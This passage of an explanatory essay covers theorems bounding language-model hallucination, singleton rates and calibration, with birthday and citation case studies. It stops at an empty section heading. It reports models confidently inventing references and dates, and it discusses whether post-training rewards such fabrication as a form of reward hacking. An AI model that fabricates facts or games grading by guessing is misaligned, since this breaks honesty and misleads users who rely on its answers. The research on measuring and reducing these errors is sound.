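# Arbitrary facts and rule-governed knowledge in the statistical bounds on hallucination

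## What the hallucination bounds say, and about which models

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, such as a wrong date of birth or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. In one early case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented court cases, which they had believed to be real. Most explanations attribute hallucinations to a defect, such as false or outdated text in the training data or a weakness in the model's design.

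Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even if its training text is flawless. This rate can be estimated from the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound that covers all kinds of errors and allows for questions and the answer "I don't know". Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announced a *Nature* article of that title by the same four authors. Both bounds rest on assumptions that hold for some kinds of knowledge but not others, so their practical meaning depends on the kind of fact.

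### Prediction and pretraining

In these theorems, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string, and the probabilities add up to one. Real models assign a probability to each token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole document, so a next-token predictor and a distribution over documents are mathematically equivalent.

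The same model can therefore predict text or generate it, but the two uses have different requirements. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even when the next word turns out to be "salad". A model that writes a full report of who ate the sandwich, where and on which day will almost always write something false.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining they fit it to a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. In post-training they adjust the base model, often with the aim of reducing hallucinations. The bounds concern the first stage, where the usual objective is to minimize the cross-entropy loss:

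L(p̂) = average of −log p̂(x), over texts x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution that the training text comes from, p̂ ("p-hat") is the model's distribution, and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text x. With natural logarithms, a text that the model gave probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that it gave 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. The formula does not depend on whether a text is true. A false sentence that never occurs in the data adds nothing to the loss directly, but the probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the model gives that sentence is unavailable for text that does occur.

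A base model does not necessarily make errors. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites a random document from an error-free training set, but both predict new text very poorly. A model with p̂ exactly equal to p would also make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data. To rule out the degenerate cases, the theorems assume calibration, a condition that a reasonably fitted model satisfies.

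### Calibration

A weather forecaster, the standard example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on. Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

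Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to the pieces of information in a model's text. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with probability z occur in natural text with probability z on average, but individual statements may occur more or less often. Suppose a model gives probability 1/10,000 to each of 1,000 statements, which together make up 10% of its output. Calibration requires that they also make up 10% of the statements in natural text. Half of them could occur twice as often as the model generates them, and the other half could be false and never occur. The model would still be calibrated, though these false statements would make up 5% of its output.

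Kalai and Vempala measure departures from this ideal by sorting statements into bins according to the probability the model gives them, then spreading each bin's total true probability evenly over its members. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between the resulting distribution and the model's own, a number between 0 and 1. They work with statements because a model can be well calibrated on tokens and still write mostly gibberish, as did the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it.

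The 2025 bound needs less. Kalai and colleagues look at a single cut-off, 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous outputs. Let A be the set of all outputs to which the model gives more than this probability. Then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

is the gap between the share of the model's own output that falls in A and the share of the training distribution that does. An auditor could estimate it by drawing a sample from each and counting.

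δ should be small after pretraining because otherwise a simple adjustment to the model would lower its loss. Suppose we multiply the probability of everything in A by a factor s and then rescale so that the total is one again. The loss changes by −p(A)·log s + log(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A)), and the slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ up to its sign. If 70% of training text falls in A but only 60% of the model's output does, the slope is −0.1, so a small increase in s lowers the loss. At a minimum, no such improvement is possible. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment and that training finds it. A small δ doesn't mean the model has learned much, since a uniform distribution over all plausible strings also has δ = 0.

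### Facts seen once

Calibration links falsehood to something one can count. Suppose the training data consist of ten statements of birthdays. Ada's appears four times, Ben's three times, and Cleo's, Dev's and Eva's once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source will concern a birthday not yet on the list. One cannot observe it directly, because the data lack those birthdays.

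Alan Turing's simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the size of the sample. In the example it is 3/10. To see why this is reasonable, we can remove each of the ten statements in turn and treat it as the next one to arrive. Ada's birthday is still on the list after one copy is removed, but Cleo's, Dev's and Eva's are not, so three of the ten statements would each give a birthday that is missing from the other nine.

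A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton (Kalai and Vempala call it a "monofact"), and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. For a sample of n statements, this rate estimates the missing mass to within roughly 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution. That margin is about as large as the estimate itself with ten statements and about a tenth of a percentage point with a million. In the 2025 version, a singleton is a question that receives exactly one real answer in the data, so an example that reads "I don't know Zdan's birthday" adds to the number of examples but not to the number of singletons.

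Even in a corpus the size of the web, some facts appear only once. Developers try to remove duplicates, and much public text, such as the minutes of meetings, records unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. In the power-law distributions common in language, the fraction of items that appear just once often stays constant as the sample grows.

### The two inequalities

In its simplest form the first result is that, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the training data,

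hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

where |F| is the number of true facts of the kind in question, |H| the number of plausible falsehoods of that kind, and n the number of training documents. The idea behind it is that a calibrated model must spend about as much probability on unseen statements as the missing mass, and that nothing in the data tells it which unseen statements are true. Take a million documents, a singleton rate of 30%, a miscalibration of 5% and a million falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms come to less than one percentage point, and the model must hallucinate at least 24% of the time.

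The term with the 300 is negligible for facts with very many false variants, such as citations. For birthdays in a fixed format, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 0.82 and the bound is nearly always vacuous. Lowering the confidence from 99% to 90% cuts the 300 to 30 and the term to 0.08. Later work on birthdays needed a sharper theorem.

Kalai and Vempala assume an idealized world in which documents are independent and contain at most one fact each, the training text contains no false statements, and no unseen candidate is much likelier to be true than the average one (regularity). They assume nothing about the architecture or the training algorithm. They also show that the bound applies separately to each type of fact, with its own singleton rate, so for the same model it can be high for one type and zero for another. A better proof could not raise the bound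 much, because some nearly calibrated models hallucinate at no more than about the singleton rate.

The 2025 result starts from a yes/no task that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Split the plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training distribution p produces only valid ones. Now build a test. With probability one half, draw a valid output from p; otherwise pick an error uniformly at random from E. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: answer "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "error" if it is not. Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model, when it generates text, produces an error. Then, for any base model,

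err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets and δ is the calibration gap defined above.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a falsehood, in which case the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, which counts directly toward err. It can also reject a truth, which means that some of the training distribution lies below the cut-off. By calibration, the model then has at least as much of its own probability below the cut-off, up to the gap δ. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are |V| of them with no more than 1/|E| each, so the rest must be on errors. The factor 2 corrects for the half-and-half mixture in the test.

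For example, if the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test, there are 364 possible errors for every valid output, and δ = 0.02, then at least 17.7% of the model's outputs are errors.

A similar bound applies to questions. Each prompt c has a set V_c of valid responses and a set E_c of erroneous ones, and the middle term becomes the largest |V_c| divided by the smallest |E_c|. When a question has one right answer and one wrong one, that ratio is 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

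This bound is more general than the first because it applies regardless of why the classifier fails. The data may contain no pattern, the model may be unable to express the pattern, or the answer may take too long to compute. In all three cases, the error carries over into generation. If the classifier succeeds, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the theorem gives no positive lower bound on the error rate.

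### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary when no rule determines it, so one cannot infer from the training data which of the unseen candidates are likely to be true. A fact is systematic when its truth follows from a rule that can be learned from other examples. Their example is 572 < 120523. Hardly any training set will contain that inequality, but a model that has learned to compare numbers does not need to have seen it. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, and they note that many people would classify such mistakes as errors of reasoning or arithmetic.

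The 2025 paper models an arbitrary fact as a question whose correct answer is chosen uniformly at random from the possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Under this model, knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. The paper contrasts birthdays with spelling. A classifier can learn to tell valid spellings such as "Greetings" from errors such as "Greatings" because the same spellings recur throughout the data, but it has no pattern to learn that would distinguish one stranger's correctly stated birthday from another's incorrect one.

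Under this definition, arbitrariness has little to do with difficulty. Long multiplication is hard but systematic, while a neighbor's date of birth is easy to state but arbitrary. Arbitrariness alone is also not enough for the first bound, because an arbitrary fact that appears many times in the data adds nothing to the singleton rate.

### Models outside the bounds

In the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala reject the idea, suggested by their title, that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say more bluntly that it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's public summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

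Under the inequality, a model that never errs on unlearnable facts has to be badly calibrated to its training text. Suppose 5% of the training examples are admissions of ignorance, and a model answers "I don't know" to everything. All of its output lies above the cut-off, compared with 5% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.95 and the lower bound vanishes.

Post-training can cause that departure. Measurements on GPT-4 from 2023, which both papers reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it, though on multiple-choice questions, a much simpler setting than free generation. But losing calibration does not by itself make a model more truthful. In a talk that shares the title of the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argued that post-training often makes hallucination worse, because it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error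 and so rewards confident guessing. Under such grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, with t stated in the instructions. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

The bounds are also only lower limits on error. A model may make additional errors when it repeats falsehoods from its training data or is given prompts unlike anything in that data.

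Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which amounts to t = 1/2 in the scheme above. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

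In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates on this measure of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor.

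All of these models have been through post-training, and nobody has published their singleton rates or their δ, so the figures cannot test the theorems. They do show that a finished product need not guess whenever it lacks an answer. The firm's rate also differs from err because its denominator leaves out correct answers. The October scores work out to about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions for Argon, about 5 for Carbon and about 17 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also gave the most right answers, about 65 per hundred, against 58 for Carbon and 48 for Argon.

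## A stranger's birthday: a fact with no pattern, seen at most once

On 11 May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

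Three answers about one person illustrate the problem but cannot test a theorem. DeepSeek-V3 had also been through post-training, so it could have replied "I don't know" without contradicting any bound. Birthdays still suit the bounds better than almost any other kind of fact, because nothing else about a stranger determines the date, and public text may mention it once, in an obituary, or never. In OpenAI's public summary, Kalai and colleagues compare the task to labeling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labeled photographs, but even an advanced one cannot learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph.

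### The Arbitrary Facts model

Kalai and colleagues make this intuition precise with a model of how facts and training text arise. Question c comes up with probability μ(c) and has a set R_c of candidate answers, which for a birthday are the 365 dates of an ordinary year. The correct answer, a_c, is drawn uniformly at random from R_c, independently for each question. In the training text, the reply to question c is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise.

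Both replies count as valid, so each question has two valid responses and, for birthdays, 364 erroneous ones. The training text never contains a wrong date.

The model puts no restriction on μ. The theorem requires only that the answers be random, so it still holds if people ask about Einstein a million times as often as about a village librarian.

Two of the simplifications are less realistic. The first is that each fact has a single wording, which the DeepSeek prompt achieved by fixing the date format. The second is that the training examples are questions with replies, drawn from the same distribution as the questions the model is later asked. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where either assumption fails, but they do not prove it.

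There is no shorter description of strangers' birthdays than the full list. In learning theory, the VC dimension measures this lack of pattern. For a family of yes/no rules, it is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. With one claimed birthday for each of a million people, any combination of true and false claims is possible, so the VC dimension is at least a million. It is no larger, because two different dates for the same person cannot both be right. The number of examples that a learner needs in the worst case grows with the VC dimension, and therefore with the number of people.

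### The theorem

For any algorithm that fits a model to N training examples of this kind, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and the other symbols mean what they did before. This is Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper and Theorem 3 in the *Nature* article by the same researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech.

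The 99% probability is taken over both the random assignment of birthdays and the random selection of training examples. The birthdays have to be random because, for any fixed assignment, some algorithm happens to output exactly those dates. The theorem shows that no algorithm can beat the bound in more than 1% of cases, however large its model and however long it computes.

In the *Nature* article's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The singleton rate of 20% has to be a share of training examples, not of people. In the earlier list, Cleo, Dev and Eva are three of the five people but account for only three of the ten statements, so sr is 0.3, not 0.6.

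The theorem also doesn't imply that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong, because a model that memorizes well can reproduce Cleo's birthday after one occurrence in the training data. The errors come from birthdays that are missing from that data.

### Why it holds

The proof first relates the share of singletons (sr) to the missing mass, which here is the probability that the next example answers a question that the training data didn't answer. Turing's estimate doesn't account for abstentions, so Kalai and colleagues treat every "I don't know" as the same item, whatever the question. That item can add at most one singleton. Swapping one of the N training examples for another changes sr by at most 2/N, which keeps it close to its average. The missing mass also stays close to its average, and the two averages are within 1/N of each other. Whatever the facts are about, sr and the missing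 mass therefore differ by no more than about 11/√N with 99% probability, or 1.1 percentage points with a million examples.

The next step uses arbitrariness. If the training data left a question unanswered, the algorithm had no information about the answer, because other people's birthdays are independent of it and an "I don't know" reveals nothing about the date. The result is therefore the same whether the date is chosen before or after training, so we may suppose it is chosen afterwards. The supplement to the *Nature* article by the OpenAI and Georgia Tech team calls this the "key trick".

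By then the trained model is final, and so is the list of dates that it accepts when it serves as a classifier, meaning those to which it gives more than the cut-off probability. Suppose there are R candidate dates and the classifier accepts k of them. Half the time, the Is-It-Valid test presents the correct date. Since that date is equally likely to be any of the R, the classifier wrongly rejects it with probability 1 − k/R. The other half of the time, the test presents a random wrong date. Averaged over the possible birthdays, this date is also equally likely to be any of the R, so the classifier wrongly accepts it with probability k/R. Its expected error is

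½ · (1 − k/R) + ½ · (k/R) = ½

The error rate doesn't depend on k, the number of dates the classifier accepts. A classifier that rejects all 365 dates misses every correct one but accepts no wrong ones. One that accepts 73 dates misses 80% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. If correct and wrong dates are equally likely to be tested, both classifiers are wrong half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

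This half is an average, and a model could be lucky with one person. It cannot be lucky with very many, because no unanswered question carries much weight. With a million training examples, any question that gets an answer more often than about once in 50,000 examples has almost certainly had one already. The unanswered questions are therefore numerous and individually rare, and a standard result on sums of independent quantities, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far their total can stray from its average. Together with the margin from the singleton count, this gives

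2 · err_iiv ≥ sr − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

The inequality from the previous section gets us from classification error to generation error. It doubles the classification error, then subtracts δ and the ratio of valid to wrong responses, which here is 2/min|E_c|. Each percentage point of missing mass adds half a point of classification error, so after doubling it adds a full point of wrong answers.

### If the data hold a clue

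The argument fails if the training data contain anything that bears on the answer, because the date can then no longer be drawn after training without changing the result. Suppose a profile of a woman mentions a twin brother, and another document gives his birthday. The data never state her birthday, but a classifier that accepts only her brother's date will make no errors about her.

In general, let q be the probability that the correct date is among the k accepted ones. The expected error is then

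½ · (1 − q) + ½ · (k − q)/(R − 1)

This equals one half only if q = k/R, the value expected by chance. If a clue lets the classifier accept a single date that is right half the time, the error on that question drops to about a quarter, and to zero if a rule determines the answer. Small departures from chance weaken the theorem only a little. If slightly more people were born in one season than in another, q would rise only slightly above k/R.

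The 2024 theorem relies on a similar assumption, regularity, and two 2026 papers examine its consequences. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that regularity leaves a model almost no chance of discovering unseen truths. On average, the probability that a model places on unseen truths cannot exceed the highest chance that any single unseen statement has of being true. That chance is tiny under regularity because few plausible statements are true.

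For scientific facts, they instead assume a "frontier" of unseen candidates that the data make more plausible than the rest, each true with a probability between two constants, α and β. If the candidates a model generates from this frontier have an average probability γ of being true, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 1/2, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood. For a stranger's birthday, γ = 1/365, so the formula gives one correct date for every 364 wrong ones.

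In experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. A high singleton rate thus means that much remains unseen. The amount of structure in the facts determines whether a model can generate any true statements about what it hasn't seen.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, separate the roles of calibration and arbitrariness. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. This happens with birthdays because, on average, 364/365 of the probability a model puts on dates for an unseen birthday falls on wrong dates. Calibration matters because it forces a model to innovate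 when the missing mass is large. Making the model less calibrated reduces its errors only if it names fewer dates for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose that a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, so that sr = 0.2, and that the model is perfectly calibrated at the cut-off, so that δ = 0. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With a million examples the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 0.118. That leaves

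err ≥ 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118 ≈ 0.08

With ten billion examples, the third term falls to 0.002 and the bound rises to 0.19. That is more birthday statements than there are people alive, but a hundred million are enough for a bound of 0.18. With fewer than about 330,000, the bound is negative and gives no information. The negative value comes from the margins in the proof and does not mean that small training sets produce fewer hallucinations.

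The 2024 bound gave nothing useful for birthdays because its proof relies on Markov's inequality, which uses only an average, so the bound's penalty grows tenfold between 90% and 99% confidence. In the newer proof the answers are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the confidence level enters only through a logarithm. At ten billion examples, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence raises the third term only from 0.0017 to 0.0019. The newer proof requires a stronger assumption, since its Arbitrary Facts model allows no dependence between facts, while the older proof's regularity assumption allows some.

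### A model that reaches the bound

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound could hardly be higher. They describe an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training data and reproduces it with the right frequency. For a question whose answer it has not seen, the algorithm outputs "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c, the rate at which people give that response to the question, and otherwise outputs a date chosen uniformly at random.

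The resulting model is calibrated. On questions answered in its training data, it matches the training distribution exactly. On the others, it gives all 365 dates the same probability, so either all of them lie above a given cut-off or none do, and their total probability is correct in both cases. The gap δ is therefore zero, and the supplement to the *Nature* article proves that it is also zero at every other cut-off.

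This model errs only when it guesses, and for birthdays 364 of every 365 guesses are wrong. Its error rate is therefore the missing mass times 364/365. With 99% probability,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

With sr = 0.2, that is at most 0.212 for a million examples and at most 0.200 for ten billion. At ten billion, the lower and upper bounds are less than one percentage point apart, so the singleton rate is very close to the error rate of the best calibrated model.

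The algorithm is an idealization because it needs a perfect memory of the training data and the rate at which people answer each question, including questions it has never seen answered. Real models have neither and may do worse. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate in the data for simple word-pair models and for transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies with birth dates. Hallucination rose with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50% in the word-pair models.

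### Saying "I don't know"

The theorem already allows for admissions of ignorance in the training text, and adding them helps less than one would expect. Suppose we add one "I don't know" for every answer in the data, spread evenly over the questions. The number of examples doubles while the number of singletons stays the same, so sr falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the error rate of the memorize-or-guess model falls with it. But half of its responses are now abstentions, and one in five of the dates it names is still wrong. It also abstains on half of the questions whose answers it has memorized, because a calibrated model abstains as often as the writers of its training text did, whether or not it has seen the answer.

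A better policy is for the algorithm above to keep its memory but answer "I don't know" to every question whose answer it has not seen. It then makes no errors. This policy also worsens calibration, but less than always abstaining does. δ equals the missing mass, or about sr, and the lower bound falls to roughly zero. If the model replaces only half of its guesses with abstentions, then for sr = 0.2 both the error rate and δ are about 0.1. In this setting, δ rises by one point for each point of hallucination that the model avoids.

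Such a model must identify which answers it lacks, which is difficult. The three dates from DeepSeek-V3 suggest one method, which is to ask the same question several times. A model that has memorized a birthday should give the same date each time, while one that guesses uniformly would repeat its previous answer only once in 365 tries on average.

The OpenAI and Georgia Tech researchers tested a check of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%.

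Right answers fell too, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the Arbitrary Facts model, the loss should be close to zero, because hardly any guess is right. Some of this loss may come from mistakes in judging whether two answers agree. But losses of seven and ten points suggest that many of the discarded answers were better than blind guesses because the models had partial knowledge of the facts.

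## The title of a paper: a fact with no pattern, seen many times

No rule gives a paper's exact title from its authors, subject and year. Someone who knows a million other titles can write a plausible one but is unlikely to produce the right one. Titles are therefore about as arbitrary as birthdays, and Kalai and Vempala use references to articles as an example of arbitrary facts. They still see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because they expect most titles to appear more than once in the training data.

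Authors and institutions want people to notice their work. Even an uncited paper's title often appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes whose operators compete to list every paper. Each citation adds the title to another paper's reference list. If most titles appear at least twice, few are singletons, and the lower bound on errors about titles is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for papers so new, perhaps a day old, that their titles have not yet appeared elsewhere.

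Models have still invented titles. On 9 May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles suit a computer scientist who works on learning theory, so the models had some relevant information but not the title itself.

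### How often models invent references

According to the survey in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), research on invented references began with Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. More recently, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, collected 375,440 references from 13 models on topics in computer science and found that the share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%.

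In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. In 55% of the responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references.

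Fifty of the passages had been printed with an invented reference, but the models almost never reproduced it and generally made up a different one, so they were not simply repeating falsehoods from their training data. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the correct authors only 52% of the time, against 97% for the journal and 96% for the year. When it got the authors wrong, it typically named the first one correctly and invented the others.

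Some of these references end up in the literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They compared the share of references they could not match with the share before language models were widely used, and estimated that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025.

### Invention and citation counts

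If repetition makes errors about a fact less likely, models should recall authors more accurately for highly cited papers. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested this on 9,108 papers from eight sciences. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. The error rate was the share of names, in the true list and the model's list combined, that were wrong or missing. For papers with at most two citations, it was above 98% in all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of the citation count lowered the odds of an error by about a third, after adjustment for field, year, title length and number of authors.

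A smaller study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), supports the same conclusion. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references, of which 81 were at least partly real. Among those 81, the match between the model's reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word.

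Both studies use citation counts to estimate how often a paper appears in the training data, which most developers don't publish. Zhong and colleagues checked this by searching an open training corpus of 6.1 trillion tokens for titles together with the first author's name. For 499 papers with at most two citations, they found an average of 0.02 matches per paper. The search was strict and must have missed many mentions, since capitalizing every word of the title cut the average for the most cited papers from 661 matches to 18. Google searches for rarely cited papers, by title and full author list, returned a median of two results. Kalai and Vempala's assumption may therefore hold for the web as a whole but fail for a filtered training set. If a paper is missing from the training data, a model makes errors about it for the same reason it makes errors about a stranger's birthday, because the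 fact was not in the data.

Even so, obscure papers need not raise the singleton rate much, because the rate is a share of training examples and most examples come from famous papers. Zhong and colleagues drew their sample from 1.92 million papers. About 708,000 of these have at most two citations, but the averages for each field imply some 57 million citations in total. If we treat each citation as a training example and suppose that all 708,000 papers have exactly one, singletons still make up only 1.2% of the examples. The theorem's bound is an average over questions in which each paper comes up in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Zhong and colleagues asked about obscure papers far more often than that, so their 98% does not contradict a bound of about 1%.

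### The effect of post-training

The bounds concern base models, but most of the models in these studies had been post-trained. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared 12 open models from three families at successive stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in the three base models, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points.

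Post-training leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a shortage of memory cannot by itself explain this jump. More likely, memory limits which papers a model has stored, while post-training strongly affects whether it names a paper when it has none stored. Naboulsi tested whether models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced, and concluded that this is possible but unproven, since simply following the request could produce the same results.

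### Memory as a test of membership

Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a possible cause of invented references. A model may have far more parameters than there are papers, but those parameters must also hold everything else it knows. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out what limited memory implies. They assume that the training data contain every true claim, so the singleton theorem does not apply. A model with perfect memory could then avoid all errors by rejecting every claim it had not seen.

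In this setting, u claims are plausible, and n of them, chosen at random, are facts. Training compresses the list of facts into a memory. When the model is then given a claim, it uses this memory to return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be on the list. This is a membership test, a problem that computer scientists studied long before language models.

A classic solution is the Bloom filter, from 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. To add an item, the filter uses a fixed formula to convert the item into several positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up an item, it checks whether the bits at that item's positions are all one. An item on the list always passes, but an item that is not on the list also passes if other items happen to have set all of its bits. The filter saves space by accepting some items that are not on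 the list.

Guo and Li ask how much memory any such test needs when facts are sparse, meaning that n is a tiny fraction of u. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts and μ_N the distribution of scores that it gives to falsehoods. The least memory per fact, in bits, is the KL divergence between them,

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = sum over scores x of μ_K(x) · log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)),

minimized over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within given limits. It measures how far the scores of facts differ from those of falsehoods. If the two distributions are identical, the model needs no memory and its scores are useless.

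For a filter that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of falsehoods, the formula reduces to log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. One way to achieve this is with a long public list of random sets, each of which includes any given claim with probability ε. With three facts and ε = 1/10, about one set in 1,000 contains all three. The memory only has to store the position of the first such set, which takes about 10 bits, or 3.3 per fact, matching log₂(10). The theorem shows that no method can do better when facts are sparse.

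### A title among a million

Suppose that each paper has one true title and a million plausible wrong ones. To accept every true title but only one in 1,000 wrong ones, a model needs log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits per paper. It would still accept 1,000 wrong titles for each paper, so if it picked at random among the titles it accepts, it would be right once in 1,001 attempts. Each additional bit halves the number of wrong titles accepted, and getting down to one takes about 20 bits in total.

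The general inequality of 2025 applies here, but it greatly understates how much of the model's output is false. The model wrongly accepts 0.1% of the errors and rejects no valid title, so it gets 0.05% of the Is-It-Valid test wrong, and the bound implies that at least 0.1% of its output is false. If it spreads its probability evenly over the titles it accepts, it is perfectly calibrated at the cut-off, but 99.9% of its output is false.

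The same arithmetic may explain another result from Zhong and colleagues. When they asked GPT-4o to choose the correct list of authors from four, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, even on papers with at most two citations. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but often fails to retrieve it. However, very little knowledge would be enough for that score. A model that stored three bits per paper would accept one wrong list in eight, and if it chose at random among the lists it accepted, it would score about 77% after the same correction. It would also accept 125,000 out of a million wrong lists, so the three bits would be nearly useless for writing the list unaided.

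### Why the errors are confident

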